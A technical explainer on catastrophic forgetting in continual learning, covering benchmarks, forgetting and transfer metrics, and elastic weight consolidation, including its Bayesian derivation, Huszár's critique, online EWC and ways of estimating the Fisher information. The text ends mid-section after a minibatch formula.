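# Parameter isolation and weight regularisation against catastrophic forgetting

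## Catastrophic forgetting and how it is measured

Catastrophic forgetting is the sharp loss of performance on earlier tasks when a neural network trains on a later one. It is a central obstacle to continual learning, in which one system trains on a sequence of tasks with little or no access to the data from earlier ones. A network that can tell cats from dogs usually gets worse at it after training only on cows and horses, and sometimes does no better than guessing. This makes updates expensive, because companies tend to retrain the whole network from scratch on old and new data together, according to van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi's (2024) review, *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*.

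Interference between tasks proved more severe than researchers had expected. In 1989 McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on 17 addition facts involving the number one, then on 17 involving the number two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within five trials on the twos, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth. *Connectionist models of recognition memory* (Ratcliff, 1990) reported the same rapid loss of well-learned material in networks that studied items one after another.

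### Why learning one task damages another

A neural network is a calculation that turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a probability for each possible label. Its adjustable numbers are called weights, and a modern network has millions or billions of them. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the outputs are on a set of examples. The gradient gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. A gradient step moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and training consists of many thousands of these steps.

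A network with only two weights can show catastrophic forgetting. Suppose task A requires an output of 2 when both inputs are 1. The output is then w₁ + w₂, and the loss is (w₁ + w₂ − 2)². Training on A could end, for example, at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1, where the loss is zero. Task B requires an output of 3 when the first input is 1 and the second is 0, so its loss is (w₁ − 3)². Gradient descent on B raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ unchanged. The output on task A is now 4 instead of 2, because the loss for B contains no term that penalises errors on A.

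Yet the weights w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1 solve both tasks exactly, and gradient descent on the sum of the two losses would find them. Large networks have far more room for such shared solutions. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) point out that many different weight settings give the same performance, so some good solution for B is likely to lie close to the one already found for A. They also note that forgetting does not occur when training mixes examples of all the tasks. So forgetting usually results from training on the tasks in sequence, not from a network too small to hold both.

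French traces both forgetting and the ability to generalise to the same source, a single set of weights used for every output. Giving each task separate weights removes the interference, but it can also remove the benefit of sharing.

### Stability, plasticity and two reference points

Stability is the ability to keep what was learned, and plasticity is the ability to learn something new. Freezing every weight gives perfect stability but no plasticity, while plain training gives plasticity but little stability. Most methods have a setting that trades one for the other. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term "intransigence" for a model's inability to learn a new task, which is the risk of favouring stability too much.

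Two baselines help show how well any method performs. The lower one is sequential training, in which the network learns the tasks one after another with no protection against forgetting. The upper one is usually joint training, in which the network trains on the data of all tasks together.

Joint training usually sets the upper limit on performance, but a method can in principle match or pass it. In *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022), one method reached 79.1% on a set of image tasks where joint training reached 78.8%, a tie given the error margins.

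Forgetting also does not account for the whole gap between floor and ceiling, so a method could prevent all forgetting and still fall short of joint training. In *Forgetting, Plasticity, and Co-Observation*, Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026) divided image datasets at random into four chunks, which kept the kind of data constant, and stored a frozen copy of the network after each chunk so that nothing it had learned was lost. A simple classifier using the features of all four copies still did worse than one using the features of a network trained on the accumulated data. Hess and colleagues attribute the difference to the network never seeing the chunks together, since some patterns help to lower the loss only when the examples that share them are present at once.

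### Three test settings

Scores also depend a surprising amount on what the system must work out at test time. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019) distinguished three settings by the role of the task label, which identifies the task an input belongs to. For example, a system could be trained on the ten handwritten digits in five successive pairs (0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on), then shown an image of a 7.

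In task-incremental learning, the system receives the task label with the image, so it only has to decide between, for example, 6 and 7. In domain-incremental learning, it receives no label and has to decide whether the digit is the first or second of its pair, which here means even or odd. In class-incremental learning, it also receives no label but has to identify the digit from all ten. If x is the image, c the task and y the answer within the task, the network must learn to map (x, c) to y in the first setting, x to y in the second, and x to both c and y in the third.

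The lower and upper bounds on accuracy that van de Ven and colleagues measured in 2022 show how much this matters. They drew the pairs at random for each of 20 runs and averaged the final accuracy over all five pairs.

| Setting | Question about the 7 | Floor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | 6 or 7? | 84.3% | 99.7% |
| Domain-incremental | First or second of its pair? | 60.1% | 98.6% |
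| Class-incremental | Which digit from 0 to 9? | 19.9% | 98.2% |

The ceiling is nearly the same in all three rows, so the three problems are about equally easy when all the data is available. The floor falls sharply, to 19.9%, which is what a network would score if it classified the last two digits correctly and all the others wrongly. The 60.1% in the middle row is only about ten points above chance, because guessing between two options scores 50%. If the network is nearly perfect on the last pair, it must be at about chance on the other four pairs.

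A head is an output layer that belongs to one task. Separate heads suit task-incremental learning, where the task label selects the right one. In domain-incremental learning, the system can use separate heads only if it first infers the task, and a wrong inference selects the wrong head. Class-incremental learning usually uses one output layer with a unit for every class. Many papers therefore call tests with a task label "multi-head" and tests without one "single-head", although van de Ven and Tolias object that a network can also use the label elsewhere, such as in its hidden layers.

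A task label can reveal much of the answer, or all of it if each task contains a single class, as Chaudhry and colleagues point out. The label also makes it possible to train a small separate network for each task, which prevents forgetting entirely. Van de Ven and colleagues consider this a fairer minimum baseline for task-incremental learning than plain sequential training.

### The common benchmarks

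The digit example is a real benchmark called Split MNIST. MNIST is a collection of small grey-scale images of handwritten digits, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.

Permuted MNIST creates each new task by applying one random reordering of the pixels to every MNIST image. The answers in every task are still the ten digits, which makes it a natural domain-incremental test. For a fully connected network, each task is as hard as the original but needs a different solution. *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios* (2018) describes a class-incremental version in which each digit counts as a new class under each permutation, so ten tasks yield a hundred classes.

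A deployed system would meet few changes that resemble scrambled pixels, and by 2022 van de Ven and colleagues reported that researchers had largely stopped using the test because they found it too artificial. Researchers still use it when they want to control how similar the tasks are. *The Importance of Being Lazy*, a 2025 study of how forgetting changes with network size, does this by permuting only part of each image.

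Split CIFAR divides CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes, into tasks. The name covers several protocols. Van de Ven and colleagues divided CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten classes, while Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, used twenty tasks of five classes and let the network process each example only once. Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, began with the whole of CIFAR-10 and added five tasks of ten classes from CIFAR-100. Scores from these versions are not comparable. The photographs are much harder to classify than the digits. In the class-incremental form of the ten-task version, the floor is 7.7% and even joint training reaches only 49.8%.

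### Measuring what a network keeps and gains

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato proposed testing the network on every task after each stage of training and recording the results in a grid. Below is an invented grid for three tasks. Each task is a choice between two answers, and all three share one head, so guessing scores 50%. The last row gives, for each task, the accuracy of a fresh network trained on that task alone.

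| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| After task 1 | 90 | 54 | 50 |
| After task 2 | 92 | 88 | 60 |
| After task 3 | 70 | 80 | 96 |
| Fresh network | 90 | 91 | 95 |

Final average accuracy is the mean of the row after the last task, which here is (70 + 80 + 96) / 3 = 82%. Papers report this figure most often, but it can be misleading. Van de Ven and colleagues observe in their 2024 review that a network that scores 0% on the first of two tasks and 100% on the second has the same average as one that learned only the first.

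Forgetting, in the definition of Chaudhry and colleagues, is the best accuracy a task ever had before the final stage, minus its accuracy at the end, averaged over all tasks but the last. Writing R(i, j) for the accuracy on task j after training on task i, with T tasks in all:

$$F = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(\max_{i<T} R_{i,j} - R_{T,j}\right)$$

Task 1 peaked at 92 and ended at 70, a loss of 22 points. Task 2 went from 88 to 80, a loss of 8. Forgetting is the average of these losses, (22 + 8) / 2 = 15 points.

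Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's backward transfer is a similar measure. It averages each task's final accuracy minus its accuracy just after its own training, which here gives (−20 − 8) / 2 = −14. The two measures differ in magnitude by one point because learning task 2 briefly raised accuracy on task 1 from 90 to 92, and only the first measure includes the later loss of that gain.

Forward transfer, the effect of earlier tasks on later ones, has more than one definition. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato compare the accuracy on a task just before its training with the accuracy of an untrained network. In the grid, that is 54 − 50 for task 2 and 60 − 50 for task 3, an average of +7. *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past*, a 2020 paper on protecting a network's outputs, compares the accuracy just after training with that of the fresh network. That is 88 − 91 for task 2 and 96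 − 95 for task 3, an average of −1. The same grid thus shows positive or negative forward transfer, depending on the formula. The second version is usually more informative for networks with separate heads, since an untrained head cannot be expected to make useful predictions.

*Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, shows that these measures remain standard for such models. But tests at the end of each task miss a collapse and recovery in between, so some researchers also track the lowest accuracy each task reaches after its training. *ARROW* (2026), which presents a method for agents that learn by trial and error, does this. A drop in accuracy also need not mean that the knowledge is gone. French describes experiments in which networks that seemed to have forgotten everything relearned the old material very quickly, though later work found cases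 where they did not.

### Keeping the old data, or doing without it

The main alternative to the methods that follow is replay, which stores some examples from earlier tasks and mixes them into the training on later ones. This addresses the cause of forgetting, because the loss again includes a term for the old tasks. It also trains the network on old and new data together. In experiments by Hess and colleagues, storing about 15% of the earlier data matched the performance of the frozen copies that had forgotten nothing, and storing 30% closed half of the remaining gap to joint training on the accumulated data.

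Storage is often a weak reason to avoid replay. *Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning* (2026) reports that a buffer of about 100 text examples per task took up about 3 megabytes for 15 tasks. Storage can still matter for very large scientific datasets or for a fitness band with little memory. The computation needed to revisit old tasks also grows with their number. Privacy is a stronger objection. *Gated Adaptation for Continual Learning in Human Activity Recognition* (2026), a study of wearable sensors, notes that a replay buffer holds raw recordings of a person's movements, and that privacy rules on patient monitoring may not allow a device to keep them. A second network can generate imitation examples so that the originals need not be kept, but such generators are difficult to train well on complex data.

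Without old data, only the trained network and any saved summary of a task remain. One way to protect the task is parameter isolation, which reserves some parameters for each task and prevents later training from changing them. This makes it impossible to forget what the reserved part learned, but the network must grow or use up its free weights, and the system normally needs the task label to select the right part. The other way is to keep a single shared network and add a penalty to the loss for departing from what it learned before. Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to the weights that seem to matter most for old tasks, while Learning without Forgetting penalises changes to the network's outputs. A penalty needs no task label at test time, but it only discourages forgetting, and how well it works depends on whether it protects the right things.

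## Elastic weight consolidation: penalising changes to important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds a penalty to the loss for moving weights away from their values at the end of training on an earlier task. The penalty is larger for weights that matter more to that task, so the network can still learn by changing the others. Kirkpatrick and colleagues developed the method at DeepMind in 2016. Van de Ven (2025) writes in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* that a large share of continual learning studies still include it as a baseline.

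The idea comes partly from neuroscience. When a mouse learns a new skill, some of the connections between its brain cells grow stronger, and the spines that carry them stay enlarged for months, even while the mouse learns other things. Selectively erasing the enlarged spines makes the mouse forget the skill. Kirkpatrick and colleagues describe elastic weight consolidation as a spring that ties each weight to its old value, with a stiffer spring for a more important weight.

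Others had tried quadratic penalties before EWC, but only on small models. French and Chater's 2002 version was slow because it had to recompute the curvature of the loss at every sample. ELLA, a 2013 algorithm, had to invert a matrix with as many rows as the model has parameters. The computation EWC needs grows only in proportion to the number of parameters and the number of training examples, so it is practical for large networks.

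### From Bayes' rule to a penalty

Joint training needs the loss on task A, which is impossible to compute once A's data is gone, so EWC approximates it. The derivation treats training as a search for the most probable weights.

Let θ stand for all the weights and p(D | θ) for the probability that a network with those weights assigns to the correct answers in a dataset D. The training loss is usually −log p(D | θ), which is small when the network gives the right answers a high probability. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for the weights themselves:

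$$\log p(\theta \mid D_A) = \log p(D_A \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta) - \log p(D_A)$$

Here the prior p(θ) is how plausible each setting of the weights was before any data arrived, and the posterior p(θ | D_A) is how plausible it is given the data D_A. The term log p(D_A) does not depend on θ, so it does not affect which weights are best.

When B's data arrives, the same rule applies again, with the posterior from A as the new prior:

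$$\log p(\theta \mid D_A, D_B) = \log p(D_B \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid D_A) - \log p(D_B \mid D_A)$$

The derivation so far is exact, provided the two datasets are independent given the weights. Task A's data appears on the right-hand side only through its posterior (the last term is again constant in θ). If we could store that posterior exactly, we could delete the data and still find the weights that suit both tasks.

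The original paper gives the last term as log p(D_B), as does the line-by-line derivation by Aich (2021) in *Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC)*. Huszár (2017) points out this error in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*. The term should be log p(D_B | D_A), because A's data changes which weights are plausible and therefore which data to expect from B. The error is harmless because both versions of the term are constant in θ.

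The exact posterior over millions of weights is out of reach, so EWC uses the Laplace approximation, which replaces a complicated distribution with a Gaussian (a bell curve) centred on its peak. Call the weights at the end of training on A θ*_A. If training has reached a minimum of −log p(θ | D_A), the slope there is zero. A Taylor expansion up to second order then leaves only a constant and a quadratic term:

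$$-\log p(\theta \mid D_A) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - \theta_A^*)^\top H (\theta - \theta_A^*) + \text{constant}$$

The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives and measures how sharply the function curves in each direction. A small step away from the minimum raises the loss a lot in a sharply curved direction and hardly at all in a flat one. Written as a probability, the quadratic is a Gaussian with mean θ*_A and precision (inverse variance) H. High precision for a weight means that A's data determines its value with little uncertainty.

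A network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries, and EWC simplifies it twice. It substitutes the Fisher information, multiplied by the number of training examples N_A, for the Hessian. Huszár notes that this step assumes near-perfect predictions on task A. EWC then keeps only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, one number per weight:

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_A}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\theta_A^*}(y \mid x)} \left[ \left( \frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i} \bigg|_{\theta = \theta_A^*} \right)^2 \right]$$

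To estimate the importance of weight i, EWC takes inputs from task A and, for each one, draws an answer from the network's own output probabilities. It measures how fast the log-probability of that answer changes with weight i, squares the result, and averages over many inputs and answers. The squaring is essential because, at a minimum of the loss, the gradients from different examples cancel, so their plain average would be close to zero for every weight, important or not.

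The Fisher information needs only first derivatives, which ordinary training already computes. It is never negative, so the penalty never decreases as a weight moves away from its old value. Implementations estimate the two averages differently, and the original paper did not describe its method.

Dropping the off-diagonal terms treats each weight as if it mattered on its own, although weights often compensate for one another. In the two-weight network at the start of this report, task A fixed only the sum w₁ + w₂, so moving from (1, 1) to (3, −1) doesn't affect performance on A. A diagonal penalty still discourages both changes.

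### The loss and the algorithm

With the constants removed and the signs reversed, the function to minimise while training on B is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i \left(\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i}\right)^2$$

The penalty strength λ replaces the sample size N_A. A strict Bayesian treatment would have no such tunable parameter. Huszár explains that one is useful because, with finite data, the Laplace approximation tends to understate uncertainty about the weights, so how well it works depends on the sample size. In practice, researchers try several values of λ and keep the one that performs best. Van de Ven warns against copying λ from another paper, since the right value depends on how the Fisher information is computed.

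The procedure for two tasks is short.

1. Train the network on task A in the usual way.
2. Save a copy of the weights. These are the anchors θ*_A.
3. While A's data is still available, compute F_i for every weight. Then delete the data.
4. Train on task B from the current weights, using the loss above.

During step 4, the system stores three numbers for each weight: its current value, its anchor and its importance. A network with a million weights therefore stores three million numbers, regardless of how much data task A had.

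The penalty adds λF_i(θ_i − θ*_{A,i}) to the gradient of weight i. At the first step on B, this term is zero for every weight because the weights are still at their anchors, so the first update is the same as in plain training. The term then grows in proportion to the weight's distance from its anchor, and the weight stops where the penalty balances the pull of B's loss. Kirkpatrick and colleagues describe EWC as slowing down learning on important weights, but it does not lower their learning rate. A lower rate would let a weight drift slowly but without limit for as long as B's loss kept pushing it.

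### An example with two weights

Suppose that task A has its optimum at (1, 1) and that its two weights have importances 10 and 0.1. The loss on A is then 5(θ₁ − 1)² + 0.05(θ₂ − 1)². Task B has its optimum at (3, 3), and its loss is half the squared distance to that point. Setting the gradient of the EWC loss to zero gives, for each weight,

$$\theta_i = \frac{3 + \lambda F_i}{1 + \lambda F_i}$$

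This is a weighted average of B's optimum, 3, and the anchor, 1. With λ = 1, the important weight barely moves, ending at 13/11, or about 1.18. The unimportant weight moves most of the way to B's optimum, ending at 3.1/1.1, or about 2.82.

| Training on B | End point | Loss on A | Loss on B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | (3, 3) | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2 |
| Uniform penalty of 5.05 | (1.33, 1.33) | 0.55 | 2.79 | 3.34 |
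| EWC, λ = 0.1 | (2.00, 2.98) | 5.20 | 0.50 | 5.70 |
| EWC, λ = 1 | (1.18, 2.82) | 0.33 | 1.67 | 2.00 |
| EWC, λ = 10 | (1.02, 2.00) | 0.05 | 2.46 | 2.51 |

The uniform penalty uses the average of the two importances, the strength that gives the lowest combined loss on the two tasks. Its loss is still higher than that of EWC with λ = 1 on both tasks. Changing the strength cannot make it match EWC, because the two weights always move by the same amount under a uniform penalty. A uniform penalty weak enough to match EWC's loss of 1.67 on task B would give a loss of 2.53 on task A, compared with 0.33 for EWC.

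The last three rows show the effect of changing λ. At 0.1, the important weight moves halfway to B's optimum, and performance on A worsens. At 10, the penalty starts to restrain even the weight that A hardly uses, so B's loss rises while performance on A improves little.

This example is the best case for EWC. Task A's loss is quadratic, the two weights do not interact, and the importances are exact, so with λ = 1 the penalty equals the true loss on A and EWC finds the same point as joint training. In a deep network, the quadratic approximates the loss well only near the anchor, and the importances are estimates.

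### Three or more tasks

For a third task, Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed keeping the weights close to the solutions of both A and B. In their Atari experiments they added one penalty for each task, anchored at the values the weights had when the penalty was added. Training on task C would then minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_C(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_{A,i}(\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i})^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_{B,i}(\theta_i - \theta^*_{B,i})^2$$

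Huszár objected that using separate penalties around θ*_A and θ*_B counts the data from task A twice. A penalty was pulling the network towards θ*_A while it learned task B, so θ*_B already reflects the data from A. The separate penalty around θ*_A counts that data again, and the scheme as a whole favours earlier tasks.

The bias appears even with a single weight. Suppose the losses for A, B and C are half the squared distance from 0, 6 and 12 respectively, so every importance is 1, and let λ also be 1. Joint training on all three would give the average, 6. Sequential training with EWC gives 0 after A and 3 after B. Training on C with penalties around 0 and 3 then gives (12 + 0 + 3)/3 = 5, which is too close to A's optimum. Because the anchor at 3 is itself the average of the optima for A and B, A has three times as much influence on the result as B.

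Huszár's remedy follows from applying the Laplace approximation again after each task, this time to the posterior for everything learned so far. The result is a single penalty, anchored at the most recent solution, whose importances are the sum of those from all earlier tasks:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i S_i \left(\theta_i - \theta^*_{\text{last},i}\right)^2$$

Here θ*_last is the most recent solution, and S_i is the sum of weight i's importances on all earlier tasks, each multiplied by that task's λ.

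In the example, the penalty while training on C has an anchor of 3 and an importance of 2, so the weight ends at (12 + 2 × 3)/3 = 6, the same as in joint training.

Huszár's single penalty needs only one anchor and one running sum per weight, so storage stays constant as tasks accumulate. The original scheme can also be stored as one anchor and one importance per weight because, as Kirkpatrick and colleagues had noted, a sum of quadratic penalties is itself a quadratic penalty. The two versions differ in where they place the anchor. In the example, the original scheme's combined anchor would be at 1.5 instead of 3.

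Separate penalties can also be made consistent with the Laplace derivation if each has the right centre. In the example, Huszár's formula for the centre places B's penalty at 6, where B's own loss is lowest, instead of at 3. Separate penalties are useful when an old dataset becomes available again, because the learner can drop that dataset's penalty and train on the data again. Huszár also conceded that experiments might never reveal the bias in the original scheme. A larger λ for later tasks partly offsets the bias, and an automatic search over λ could find such values without anyone noticing why they worked.

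Huszár's note appeared in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2018, and the original team replied in the same journal under the title "The elastic weight consolidation penalty is empirically valid". The reply defends the penalty by its results and does not refute Huszár's derivation. Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues (2018), including three members of the original team, answered in more detail in *Progress & Compress*. They accepted that a single penalty is often the better choice when training converges and the weights can satisfy all the penalties. But Huszár had reported no experiments, and the effect of moving the anchor in a real, nonlinear network was unclear. Once the anchor moves, no term holds the weights near the solutions of the oldest tasks. The old importances also describe the curvature at the old solutions, and recomputing them at the new solution would require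 the deleted data.

To test this, Schwarz and colleagues trained a small network on five MNIST permutations without tuning its settings, to imitate a problem too hard to learn fully. When each task lasted only 500 or 1,000 training steps, separate penalties gave higher accuracy on all five tasks. After 10,000 steps per task, keeping the early anchors made it harder to retain the most recent tasks. The single penalty did not retain the older tasks well in this test either, though it did better than plain training. Huszár's argument is mathematically correct, but it assumes that each round of training reaches a minimum, which can fail to happen in practice.

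### Online EWC

Schwarz and colleagues then built a version with a single penalty and deliberate forgetting, which they named online EWC. After task k, it updates the stored importances as

$$F^*_k = \gamma F^*_{k-1} + F_k$$

When training on the next task, online EWC penalises changes from the most recently learned weights. It weights the penalty by γF*_k, where F*_k is the running total of importances after task k and the decay factor γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.95, the importances from the first of 50 tasks shrink to about 8% of their original size by the time the network trains on the last one, since 0.95⁴⁹ ≈ 0.08.

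In online EWC, decaying the importances makes room for new tasks in a network of fixed size by weakening the protection of the oldest ones. Without decay, the importances can only accumulate, and the network eventually becomes too constrained to learn. The decay also helps when a task returns. Ideally the learner would remove that task's old contribution before adding a new one, but a running sum does not store the contributions separately, so online EWC shrinks all of them a little instead. The system therefore only has to detect that the task has changed, which is much easier than identifying the task.

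Schwarz and colleagues also rescale each task's Fisher values to a common size before adding them. A network that gives very confident outputs tends to have larger Fisher values, because small changes to its weights alter those outputs more. Without rescaling, a task could get extra protection merely because the network was confident about it.

Schwarz and colleagues compared the two versions on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, treating each of 50 alphabets as a task. Accuracy on the first alphabet fell at about the same rate under both versions as the network learned the other 49. Average accuracy over all 50 alphabets was also fairly close. The table gives these averages after one pass through the sequence and after five, along with the researchers' parameter count for each method.

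| Method | After one pass | After five passes | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 26.2% | 60.7% | 217,000 |
| EWC, one penalty per task | 67.3% | 76.0% | 11.1 million |
| Online EWC | 70.0% | 79.2% | 446,000 |
| A separate network per task | 88.3% | – | 5.68 million |

After one pass, results varied by three to five points depending on the order of the alphabets, so the difference between the two versions at that stage could be due to chance. The original scheme, when its penalties were stored separately, used more parameters than 50 separate networks, which scored far higher. Later work often uses the single penalty. Van de Ven's 2025 experiments, for example, use Huszár's version.

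### The original tests on digits

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on three Permuted MNIST tasks, using a network with two hidden layers of 400 units. With plain training, accuracy on the first task dropped when training on the second began and kept dropping. A uniform penalty preserved accuracy on the first task much better but left the network too little freedom to learn the second properly. With EWC, the network learned each new task and retained the old ones, as in the two-weight example.

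Kirkpatrick and colleagues then extended the sequence and compared EWC with dropout, a common technique that switches off random units during training. Earlier researchers had used dropout and careful tuning to reduce forgetting, but had obtained reasonable results on at most two permutations. For dropout, Kirkpatrick and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings and used early stopping, ending training on a task once the error on all permutations seen so far started to rise. Dropout still failed on longer sequences, while the error under EWC grew only modestly.

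A further experiment examined how the network fits several tasks into one set of weights. EWC could in principle divide the weights among the tasks, or it could let the tasks share them. Kirkpatrick and colleagues computed the Fisher values for two tasks, scaled each set to add up to 1, and measured their overlap. For diagonal matrices the measure works out as

$$\text{overlap} = \sum_i \sqrt{\hat{F}_{1,i}\,\hat{F}_{2,i}}$$

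The overlap between two tasks' important weights is 0 if the tasks depend on entirely different weights and 1 if the importances are proportional. When the tasks differed only in how the pixels in a central 8 by 8 square were permuted, the overlap was high in all six hidden layers. When the permutation covered 26 by 26 of the 28 by 28 pixels, the overlap was low in the early layers but remained high near the output. This makes sense, since the scrambled images have little in common as inputs but still show the same ten digits. So a soft penalty can lead to something like separate parameters where tasks differ, without anyone deciding in advance which weights each task gets.

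The original paper had no official code. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated its digit experiments in a paper with the same title, and added a version in which each task rotates the digits by a different angle. On three tasks, EWC again preserved performance on the first task better than plain training or a uniform penalty did, but it sometimes learned the later tasks slightly less well.

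On ten permuted tasks, the advantage was much smaller. EWC was clearly better on the first task, but its average over all tasks was about the same as that of plain training, which forgot relatively little in this set-up. Ten rotations, from 0° to 90°, produced more forgetting, and EWC also had the better average there. Accuracy was lower than in the original paper. Loke and colleagues suggest that differences in tuning or architecture, or possibly undisclosed training tricks, could be responsible.

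With early stopping on all earlier tasks, most tasks received only about two passes through the data, because forgetting raised the combined error long before the network had finished learning. Very high values of λ also sometimes made training diverge, because when the learning rate multiplied by λF_i is greater than 2, each gradient descent step on the penalty moves the weight past its anchor and leaves it further away than before.

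### Ten Atari games

The most ambitious test in the original paper used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards. Kirkpatrick and colleagues drew ten games at random from 19 Atari games that a standard agent, the Deep Q Network, could learn to play at human level. The agent played the games in random order, each for a long stretch, and returned to each one several times. The score for each game ran from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better, so the maximum total was 10. The reported results are averages over ten sets of games, with four runs of each.

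With plain training, the total stayed below 1, and the agent never learned to play more than one game at a time. With EWC, it learned several, and the two curves began to separate when the agent returned to games that the penalty already protected. Its total was still lower than that of ten agents each trained on a single game.

The agent had a good deal of help besides the penalty, although the result is often cited as evidence that EWC works in difficult settings. Each game had its own biases and gains in every layer. Each unit added the current game's bias to its weighted sum of inputs, then multiplied the result by that game's gain, so the games shared only the connection weights. Later games could not overwrite an earlier game's biases and gains, which makes them a limited form of parameter isolation. A gain near zero can switch a unit off for one game and leave it on for another. The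 agent also kept a separate replay buffer of recent experience for each game, and its network had about four times as many parameters as the standard one.

All this required the agent to know which game it was playing. A separate module identified the game from the pixels on the screen, and supplying the true label instead improved the score only modestly. Kirkpatrick and colleagues did not report results for an agent with the penalty but without the other additions, so the experiment shows how well the whole system performed but not how much EWC contributed.

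"Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks" suggests that the single agent still fell short of ten separate agents because the penalty left some important weights free to change. In an agent trained on one game, adding noise to weights that the Fisher information had marked as irrelevant still hurt performance.

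## How the importance of a weight is estimated

EWC and the methods most similar to it penalise the squared change in each weight, multiplied by an estimate of that weight's importance. They differ mainly in how they calculate this estimate. EWC uses the Fisher information, computed after training on a task. Synaptic Intelligence accumulates the estimate during training, from each weight's contribution to lowering the loss. Memory Aware Synapses measures how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in each weight.

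Most of the computation needed to estimate importance is spent on backward passes. One backward pass gives the gradient of a single number, such as the loss on one example, with respect to every weight.

### Five ways to compute the Fisher information

The Fisher information is averaged over both the old task's inputs and the network's own outputs. Few papers on EWC report how these averages were computed. Van de Ven compared five ways of computing them.

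Let g_i(x, y) be the gradient, with respect to weight i, of the log-probability that the trained network gives to answer y for input x. With N training examples from the old task, the exact version is

$$F_i^{\text{exact}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{y} p(y \mid x_n)\, g_i(x_n, y)^2$$

This takes one backward pass for every possible answer to every example. That is feasible with two classes, but not with a language model, which chooses among tens of thousands of word fragments at each step.

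The second version keeps the exact inner sum but uses only a random subset S of the examples, 500 in van de Ven's tests:

$$F_i^{\text{exact}(500)} = \frac{1}{500}\sum_{x \in S}\sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\, g_i(x, y)^2$$

The sampled version goes through all the examples but draws a single answer ŷ for each one from the network's own probabilities. It needs one backward pass per example, and its result is correct on average, though noisier:

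$$F_i^{\text{sampled}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} g_i(x_n, \hat{y}_n)^2, \qquad \hat{y}_n \sim p(y \mid x_n)$$

The empirical Fisher costs the same but uses the true label y_n instead of a drawn answer:

$$F_i^{\text{empirical}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} g_i(x_n, y_n)^2$$

Suppose a network gives an image a 90% probability of showing a cat and 10% of showing a dog, and one weight shifts the balance between the two answers. Its gradient is 0.1 for "cat" and −0.9 for "dog". The exact version gives 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. Sampling gives 0.01 nine times out of ten and 0.81 the tenth time, which also averages 0.09. If the image shows a cat, the empirical Fisher gives 0.01.

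Over many such images, the empirical Fisher would also average 0.09 if one in ten really showed a dog. Chaudhry and colleagues defended using it, arguing that the exact Fisher takes too much computation and that a well-trained network's predicted probabilities approach the true ones. But when the network has learned to classify all its training images correctly, the empirical Fisher is 0.01 for every one of them. Researchers in optimisation had warned against the empirical Fisher by 2019, and van de Ven suspects that continual learning researchers never heard the warning.

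### Squaring before or after adding

All four versions square each gradient separately. PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks, normally returns only the combined gradient of a minibatch, the group of examples that a network processes in one step. To get separate gradients, a programmer has to feed in one example at a time, which is slow. Many implementations square the combined gradient instead. With the data divided into M minibatches B₁ to B_M, this batched version is

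$$F_i^{\text{batched}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Big(\sum_{(x,y)\in B_m} g_i(x, y)\Big)^2$$

Avalanche and PyCIL, two popular continual learning libraries, both compute importance this way, which probably makes it the most common version in the field.

If a weight's gradient is +1 on one example and −1 on another, the weight clearly matters, because moving it in either direction makes one of the two correct answers less probable. Squaring the gradients before adding them gives 1 + 1 = 2, whereas adding them first gives (1 − 1)² = 0, which makes the weight look irrelevant.

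Random minibatches seldom cancel so neatly. Suppose half of a large dataset has gradient +1 and half −1, and each minibatch holds two examples. Half of the minibatches contain one of each and contribute nothing. The rest have a mean gradient of +1 or −1 and contribute 1, so the average is 0.5, half the correct value. Benzing (2020), in *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning*, gives the general rule. For random minibatches of b examples, the expected square of the mean gradient is

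$$\mathbb{E}\big[\bar{g}_{B,i}^{\,2}\big] = \frac{1}{b}\,F_i^{\text{empirical}} + \frac{b-1}{b}\,\bar{g}_i^{\,2}$$

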